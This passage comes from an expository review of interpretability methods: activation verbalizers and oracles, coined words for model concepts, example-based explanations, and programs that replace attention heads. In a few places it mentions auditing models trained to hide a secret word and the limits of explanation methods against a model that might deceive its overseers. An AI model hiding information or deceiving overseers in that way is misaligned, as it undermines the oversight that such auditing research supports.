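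The tests would miss a code that depends on what an explanation says rather than how it is worded, however. The explanations for the couplet included the invented quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer". If the verbalizer had learned to mention white jackets whenever a text was informal, the French version would mention them too, and the reconstructor would lose no information. Two other rewrites, removing contradictory claims and shortening the text to two or three sentences, did lower the FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both remove information. But the first result also means that contradictory claims, which cannot all be true, were helping the reconstructor. False details are common enough that the researchers advise reading explanations for their themes, especially themes that recur at several positions.

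Ratings of writing quality also fell steadily during training, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on style. Part of the cause may be that the researchers applied a logarithm to the reward to deal with a few extreme errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was noticeably better at the same FVE, though training was slower.

### Activation oracles

An alternative is to ask about an activation directly. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one or more activations at placeholder tokens, as in an NLA, but add them to the numbers already there instead of replacing those numbers. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the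 instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the tokens just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that another team had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Asking an oracle one direct question revealed the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on a single processor.

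The oracle's main convenience is that auditors can ask it specific questions, but those questions can also cause errors. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle, itself a capable language model, can build a plausible answer from the question without finding anything in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles never learned to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when their confidence is low. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, one explained a model's behaviour on a query about electronic locks with an invented theory about memorable brand names. Simply rewording a question also changed test scores by up to 10%. An NLA's verbalizer gets the same neutral prompt every time, so if its text mentions Russian speakers, the idea did not come from the auditor, though it could still come from habits the verbalizer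 learned from Claude's summaries.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that about half of the answers in one set of tests were too vague to be useful. When they asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, its answers included "10" and "12" for every problem, even one whose answer was −8369. Another test used sentences that a model might write whether or not a problem left out necessary information. They gave the oracle activations from the same words in both situations, where the model's state should have differed. The oracle's answer was the same in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it was mostly recovering the nearby words and reasoning from those.

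Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved their oracles most by training them on new questions about what a model would go on to think, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. They also suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

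The two methods can be combined. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to become the better foundation for oracles because it does not depend on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer into an oracle. It beat an oracle with no preparatory training, but first training an oracle to predict preceding tokens often worked as well and took less compute. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes another method that starts with a description written without a question, which is meant to reduce false claims.

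### Wider inputs and a reward for true claims

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve NLAs, using the open model Qwen3-8B. Their baseline read a single activation from layer 24, but some information is easier to find in other layers. For six of the secret-word models, the verbalizer revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24. They therefore gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only the layer 24 activation. The new NLA was better than the baseline at detecting concepts they had inserted at an early layer, and about as good or better on their other tests.

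They then gave the verbalizer one extra input, a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all preceding tokens, with weights learned in training. This helped it indicate when a book was written but made little difference elsewhere. Feeding in 12 neighbouring activations as separate inputs brought a similar gain, but the explanations then quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, up from 2.8.

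Averaging can also reduce the number of explanations needed for a long transcript, because one explanation can cover a whole stretch of text. Whether this works depends on how widely the relevant information is spread. The secret word appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens diluted it. When the model had made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window was longer than the passage.

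The last change addresses false claims directly. After 500 rounds of normal training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the source text and with several continuations that the model might have written. Claude scored each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added β(*s* − 5)/4 to the reward, where *s* is the score and this β is a separate constant. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially, and the only serious loss on other tests was in detecting inserted concepts.

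The reward had to be brief because verbalizers can also avoid false claims by being vague. One source text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline explanation wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. An NLA trained with the accuracy reward throughout kept the Korean-language topic but named no university, describing only an academic event in a "likely university setting". Claude could also check only claims that the source or the continuations would confirm or contradict. Under its instructions, statements about the model's inner state did not change the reward, so the reward did not directly affect the claims that auditors care about most.

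More training doesn't reliably help either. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to indicate when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information does little to help rebuild the activation, so other content gradually displaces it. An auditor choosing between two versions of an NLA could therefore do better with the one that has the lower FVE.

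## The argument for coining new words

Labels and NLA explanations both use existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words, or neologisms, to name a machine's concepts for people or human concepts for a machine.

### From different concepts to new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim begin by assuming, without proof, that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They think that some concepts belong to only one of the two, and that even those that look shared probably differ in detail. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that its 37th move in the second game, which surprised top players, may have reflected a pattern on the board that no human had thought of.

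If concepts differ in this way, understanding and controlling a machine are both problems of communication. For example, a machine's standard for "high-quality code" may not match that of the person who asks for it. Existing words name human concepts, so people who use them for a machine's concepts may misunderstand the machine. Chess players coined words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss patterns they had discovered together, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think AI researchers should do the same.

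The new words would need the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" conveys very little because it fits everything. Similarly, a full account of a network's arithmetic is too specific, and a list of its test scores is too general. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect that speakers will sort good words from bad by using them, keeping words like "doomscroll" and dropping those that are too narrow or too general. But this requires a community of speakers, and a word coined by one laboratory for one model may never have one.

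New words are also meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency of researchers to find the human-like concepts they hope to find. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. That name suggests the network has the human concept. A name such as "machine-sentiment" would remind readers that the network's concept only overlaps with the human one. Similarly, a reader who saw the hypothetical price unit labelled "machine-price" would be less surprised to find it firing on salaries, although the label doesn't show how the unit's concept differs from the human one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar risk in topic modelling, where human labels can impose a meaning on arbitrary clusters of words. None of the experiments by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tests whether a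 new label changes what readers assume.

### How a model learns a new word

To teach a model a new word, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a token, copy its embedding (its initial list of numbers) from an existing word, and adjust only the copy. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The training data consist of prompts that use the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. If an answer's gain is the increase in its log-probability since training began, the loss is:

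loss = −log σ(β · [gain of preferred − gain of rejected]) − log σ(β · gain of preferred)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training could lower this term by making both answers less likely, which produced garbled text in early runs. The second term therefore rewards making the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start.

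Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They first trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied preferred answers of the right length. Gemma never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word.

A second new word was a request for varied answers. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within *n* attempts with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for ten attempts. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was about 20% even after 100 attempts. Adding the word to the prompt raised that chance substantially.

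Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine. Interpretability needs words that convey a machine's concept to humans, and the researchers tried to create one only in the last experiment. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but the researchers could see that from the ratings themselves. The ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar difference.

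### What models say their new words mean

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain a learned word in ordinary language. They trained words for seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, with 2,100 examples each. The prompts ended with a request like "Give me a [new word] answer" and never defined the word. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it 12 questions about what such answers are like. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed Gemma's replies into one instruction.

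To check these explanations, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or the instruction, and measured how much of the trained behaviour remained. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
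| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words did better than the long descriptions on average, but only because of the word for frequent use of "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. English can express that concept, since the researchers obtained the training answers by telling another model, in English, to use "like" as much as possible. They also used English instructions to produce the training answers for the other six concepts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often put a learned word into ordinary language, but it can't show that ordinary language lacks the words.

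*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain English instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. When the goal was answers under 50 words, the new word scored 95.5% on the same scale and the instruction 94.8%. When the goal was answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%.

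An informal experiment by Hewitt and colleagues supports the thesis better. Asked for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, so the suggestion was not the mistake it had appeared to be. The same request also made Gemini 2.5 Flash much terser, whereas asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged. "Lack" therefore seems to have a use for these models that it doesn't have for people, which fits the premise that models and people have different concepts. But if a model explains its new words in ordinary ones, those may have hidden meanings too. Putting an explanation back into a prompt tests whether it works on a model, not whether a person would understand it.

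The learned word closest to a machine concept was used to request answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The concept can be defined in one sentence, but a person who knew the definition would still struggle to recognise such an answer. This concept would have been a more demanding test of self-explanation, but the table covers only the seven simpler ones.

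Later work casts doubt on how well models explain learned words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained a word for reckless advice about extreme sports, using three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. At least 93% of the time, the models could identify which answers showed the trait the word described, but they were much worse at explaining the word. When asked for a one-word meaning, Qwen sometimes answered "risky" or "careless", though "imbalance" was more common. Gemma's most common answer was "understand", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object".

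Africa and Holmes had trained these words partly on questions about the concept. In a pilot on smaller models, words trained only through requests for "a … answer" failed as names in 11 of 12 cases, because the models could not reliably use them to recognise or compare examples. Such a word may trigger a behaviour without naming a concept. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of his two papers, Hewitt acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned.

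### Rival views

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim respond to four alternatives. One is that larger models might come to share human concepts without anyone's help. They reply that meaningless changes to a prompt still alter answers in ways nobody can explain, and that machines better than people at a task will have concepts people lack. The second point is plausible but not decisive, because a machine could also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue more convincingly in *Xeno-Interpretability* that even if all large models converged on the same concepts, people might still be unable to interpret them. The evidence for such convergence has also weakened. Later research found much less agreement overall after correcting for model size, though models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

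A more serious alternative is to combine existing words into longer descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. Their remaining argument is that new words are convenient. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a much weaker claim than the "can't" in the paper's title. An auditor who kept seeing the same theme in NLA explanations would want a short name for it, and could coin one after reading the longer description.

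Short names can also help models. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. The word "XNOR" is about 15 times rarer in print than "XOR", so a short name probably helps only once a model has learned to use it. *Skill Neologisms* also found that words trained separately for different skills could work together in one prompt, which supports the hope that coined words will combine as ordinary ones do.

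A learned word may have no close neighbour in the existing vocabulary and still be easy to explain. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports training tokens that serve as instructions to use particular languages, and another token that combines two instructions. The embedding of the French token was closest to that of "French". The combining token was not close to any existing word, though "follow both instructions" describes it well enough.

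Other researchers hope for a complete map of a model's circuits. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that this is feasible for large models, and note that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of the worm. The comparison is imperfect, because artificial networks are far easier to record and alter. Still, people would need names for the parts of the map, so the map could not replace a vocabulary.

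Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's remaining opponents want an exact account with as little abstraction as possible. The three ask where such an account would stop, since below the circuits and units are the chip and its atoms. Their rebuttal holds, because raw weights are useless to a human reader. But programs and causal graphs leave out detail too, so the need for abstraction doesn't favour words in particular.

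### Naming and understanding

Naming a concept does not make anyone understand it. A researcher could call the pattern behind AlphaGo's move "thirty-seven" and still fail to spot it in another game. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, which picks out an internal structure so that researchers can measure and alter it, from interpretation, which explains what the structure represents. A coined word provides only designation, which a serial number would provide equally well.

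Examples may not settle a word's meaning either. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) compares the study of opaque algorithms to the philosopher W. V. Quine's story of a linguist who hears "gavagai" in an unknown language and can't determine exactly what it refers to. The word trained on single-sentence answers has the same problem, because those answers also fit the meanings "terse" and "without detail". Gemma's output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

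Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They argue that new words should name concepts in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. The chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that four grandmasters managed to learn are an example. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles suited to the player and answers questions. This is a reasonable reply, but the player's understanding would come mostly from the lessons rather than the new word. The approach also depends on the model's cooperation, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be better for examining a model that might deceive its overseers.

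Some concepts may be impossible for anyone to learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts" and proposes, without proof, that people with enough time and good explanations can understand everything important to a model's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument against this. If a network's possible states form an infinite set, there are more ways to divide them into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. But coined words can't describe these divisions any more than old ones can, and most of the divisions play no part in what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether any real model uses a concept people can't grasp is an empirical question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that most research concentrates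 on concepts people readily understand, so the lack of a confirmed example is only weak evidence that none exists.

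## Showing examples instead of describing them

Researchers still have to teach readers a coined word, most directly by showing cases of what it names. They can also skip the word and show only the cases. Examples don't depend on a particular vocabulary, so they can convey a concept that has no name, and they leave the reader to work out the general rule. Each example also records something the network did. The price unit reached 0.9 on "The ticket was £45", whereas the label "prices" is a guess about thousands of inputs that nobody has checked.

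Most labels are summaries of example texts. Showing the texts avoids mistakes in the summary, but not mistakes in choosing the texts.

### Choosing the examples

The examples shown are usually the top-activating ones, the ten or twenty texts on which the unit activates most strongly. For the price unit, these might include the £45 ticket, the €900 rent and "a $60 jacket", and a reader would conclude that the unit responds to prices. Nothing in the set would correct this, because text that breaks the pattern doesn't activate the unit strongly enough to be included. The reader doesn't see the weak response to "lunch costs 12 dollars" or the zero on `cp $1 backup/`, which is the only clue that the unit does not respond to code.

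Sampling from the whole range of activations would include the lunch example but probably not the script example, because a small random sample seldom includes a rare exception. Most of the snippets with zero activation will resemble "she was born in 1962", which the reader would have ruled out anyway.

A near miss is an input that looks like the top examples but does not activate the unit. Showing `cp $1 backup/` beside the £45 ticket makes the exception hard to overlook. But someone has to search for near misses, and where they look depends on what they already think the pattern is. A researcher who believes the unit tracks prices might try "cheap" and "forty dollars" and never think of shell scripts. Human concepts can therefore influence a set of examples even when it includes no description.

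### One neuron, several meanings

The examples shown for a neuron also depend on the text they are drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early Google language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence as a neuron. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with dates, and in the novels, to sentences about people taking things out of a pocket, briefcase or coat.

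To find out how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets and in 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. For random directions in activation space, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the direction.

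Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Similar sentences are close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction means.

The researchers got a more reliable picture by looking at the whole range of a neuron's activations. They sorted each collection by activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. By chance, a word's count would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance alone would almost never produce that result. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a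 consistent meaning, but far fewer than one would conclude from any single collection.

An obvious remedy is to draw examples from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from The Pile, a large collection made up of many smaller ones, and every set of top examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text. Most of the labelling methods in Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey use a single collection, though some of those collections are themselves mixtures. Even varied English snippets would not have revealed that Karne's "Olympic athletes" feature could miss a sentence in Cyrillic.

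### What people learn from example images

The best controlled evidence on how people use examples comes from older research on image networks. A popular alternative to real photographs in that research was feature visualisation, in which a computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Supporters hoped the resulting images would isolate what the unit responds to better than photographs do. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for instance, usually include the rest of the face, so they can't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face.

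Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what activates units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images (chance was 50%). Specialists did no better than other people. In a second experiment, accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones, so seeing more examples and seeing both kinds each seem to help.

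These scores come from an easy test, because the new photographs also came from the extremes. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with nine networks and over 1,900 online participants. For every network, participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images, scoring about 80%, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. For two of the networks, the researchers then drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. The participants had learned what the most extreme cases looked like but had only a limited understanding of how the unit behaved otherwise.

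Examples also do little to show which part of an input matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People were right 60% of the time with no examples and 66 to 68% with examples of any kind. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. None of the three studies gave participants a written label to compare with the images, so we can't tell from these studies whether examples work better than words.

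### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

A study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a stronger test of whether examples can convey a concept without a name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published it first as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

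AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search prefers one line of play to the others. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step of the preferred line (*z*⁺) and of weaker lines (*z*⁻). They then looked for a direction *v*, with most of its entries at zero, that satisfied:

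v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Such a direction represents something the preferred line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

The example positions for a concept are those where the same direction separates the preferred line from a weaker one. To find concepts worth teaching, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder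 because directions found in human games could rebuild them about as well as, or better than, directions found in AlphaZero's games. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

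| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterward. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Another puzzle for the same concept depended on a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but after studying the solutions solved two out of four puzzles on that concept, up from none.

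Schut and colleagues later suggested that this concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, a description that would fit many chess games. They admit that it is not obvious what the two positions have in common. The examples may have conveyed something that words could not. Alternatively, the direction may not have stood for a single concept, and the grandmaster may have learned something more general.

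The results can't settle this, because the grandmasters, unlike the machine student, did not study random AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, although they think this is less likely for players who already do so routinely. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because the researchers divided the puzzles at random, with only about four per concept in each round.

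Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, it should be at least 0.32, given eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the lessons had no effect, there would still be about a 5% chance of scores rising on at least eight of the ten concepts where they changed.

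*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* cites the study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable. The scores make it plausible that they were learnable, but Schut and colleagues claim only a proof of concept. World champions are also unusually good at learning from positions, and Schut and colleagues note that other people may need a different kind of teaching.

### When readers disagree

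The main objection to examples is that readers turn them into words anyway, and different readers choose different words. Someone who looks at the price unit's top snippets and thinks "prices" has labeled the unit, but nobody else can see the label to correct it. Readers also differ in how readily they see patterns. In the BERT study, one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. In the study with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much participants' choices agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average never exceeded 0.40.

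When readers disagree, a test on unseen examples can show whose predictions are right. Suppose one reader concludes that the unit responds to prices and another that it responds to any number after a currency sign. The unit fires on "a fine of $300", as only the second reader would predict, but it does not fire on `cp $1 backup/`, as only the first would predict, so both rules need changing. The test also works for readers who can't put their rule into words, as the final round of chess puzzles did. If two readers make the same predictions on every input, it hardly matters that they use different words.

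This is a good reply, but it depends on where the unseen examples come from. Someone who thought neuron 221 detected questions about songs might do well on new Quora questions but would fail on novels. Someone who had learned only the extreme activations would pass Borowski and colleagues' test but struggle with the harder version. The test therefore needs text from other sources, moderate activations and near misses, as does a good set of examples.

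Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards. Researchers already use language models to score labels, and a model could take this test for far less money. But its success would not show that a person had learned anything from the examples.

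## Programs that can replace a component

A computer can test a program on any number of unseen examples without a human reader. A program also avoids the vagueness of a label. The four-line function for the price unit returns 0.9 for "a fine of £300", and that output is either right or wrong. The strongest argument for code is that researchers can replace a component with the program that explains it, running the network with the program's output instead of the component's. If the program is wrong in a way that matters, the network's behaviour changes.

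### From logical formulas to Python

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) explained neurons in an image classifier with logical formulas. They started from 1,105 concepts that people had marked in photographs, joined them with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the formulas that best matched the regions where each neuron was active. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average overlap with the neurons' activity from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low.

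Other researchers worked from programs towards networks. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A compiler can turn any RASP program into a transformer (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). One such compiler, Tracr, gives researchers networks whose algorithms they already know. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead trained transformers under constraints that guaranteed they could be converted exactly into Python. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues extracted Python code from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks this way. All of these methods needed specially built or very small networks.

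### Writing programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues applied the idea to the ordinary pretrained language models BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which have 1,664 attention heads in total. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read from and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. The researchers ran the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded each head's weights for each text in a table with one row per token. This table is called the head's attention pattern.

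They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest 2.5% of a head's weights and asked for a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. For a head that links numbers to currency signs, the function might be:

```
def attention(tokens):
    weights = zeros(len(tokens), len(tokens))
    for i in range(len(tokens)):
        if i > 0 and tokens[i - 1] in {"$", "£", "€"}:
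            weights[i, i - 1] = 1.0
        else:
            weights[i, 0] = 1.0
    return weights
```

To score a function, they compared its predicted pattern *P* with the real pattern *A*, entry by entry:

overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

Suppose that at "45" in "the ticket was £45", the real head puts 0.8 of its weight on "£" and 0.2 on the first token, while the function puts all of it on "£". Across the two tokens, the smaller weights add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. In general, if the function and the head agree on a share *m* of the weight, the overlap is *m*/(2 − *m*), which is a little lower than *m* unless *m* is 0 or 1.

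Claude revised each function once, after seeing the sentences on which the function had done best and worst. The researchers kept whichever version scored higher on sentences they had held back. Finally, they compared each head with all the programs written for the same model's heads and chose the program with the highest overlap. Producing the whole library cost about $150.

The best programs had an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By the formula above, these overlaps correspond to 82% to 88% of the weight being in the right place. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and the paper does not explain the difference. BERT's heads were harder to match, perhaps because they can also read from later tokens.

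In the substitution test, the researchers replaced each head's own pattern with the program's, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 11.6.

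The program replaces only the part of the head that determines which tokens it reads from. The head's learned weights still determine what it copies from them. A complete program for the currency head would also have to specify what information about "£" the head copies to "45".

### Heads that do very little

Hayes and colleagues ran two controls to put the 16% rise in context. In one, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that mostly reads from the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. In the other, they deleted heads by setting their output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than substituting the programs, whatever share of the heads was changed. In TinyLlama, however, the effects of deletion and substitution were indistinguishable until about a quarter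 of the heads had been changed.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot ignore every token. But the information it copies from the first token is often close to zero, so putting the weight there has nearly the same effect. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), this helps models avoid mixing too much information between positions.

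In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output predicted whether it was inactive better than its attention pattern did. The overlap score uses only the attention pattern, so a program can score highly even when the head it describes contributes almost nothing.

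Attention sinks also make the wrong-category control less informative. A wrong program can take a head that was adding almost nothing and make it copy irrelevant information at full strength. The resulting damage shows that the pattern matters, but almost any program that kept the head's output small would have done better.

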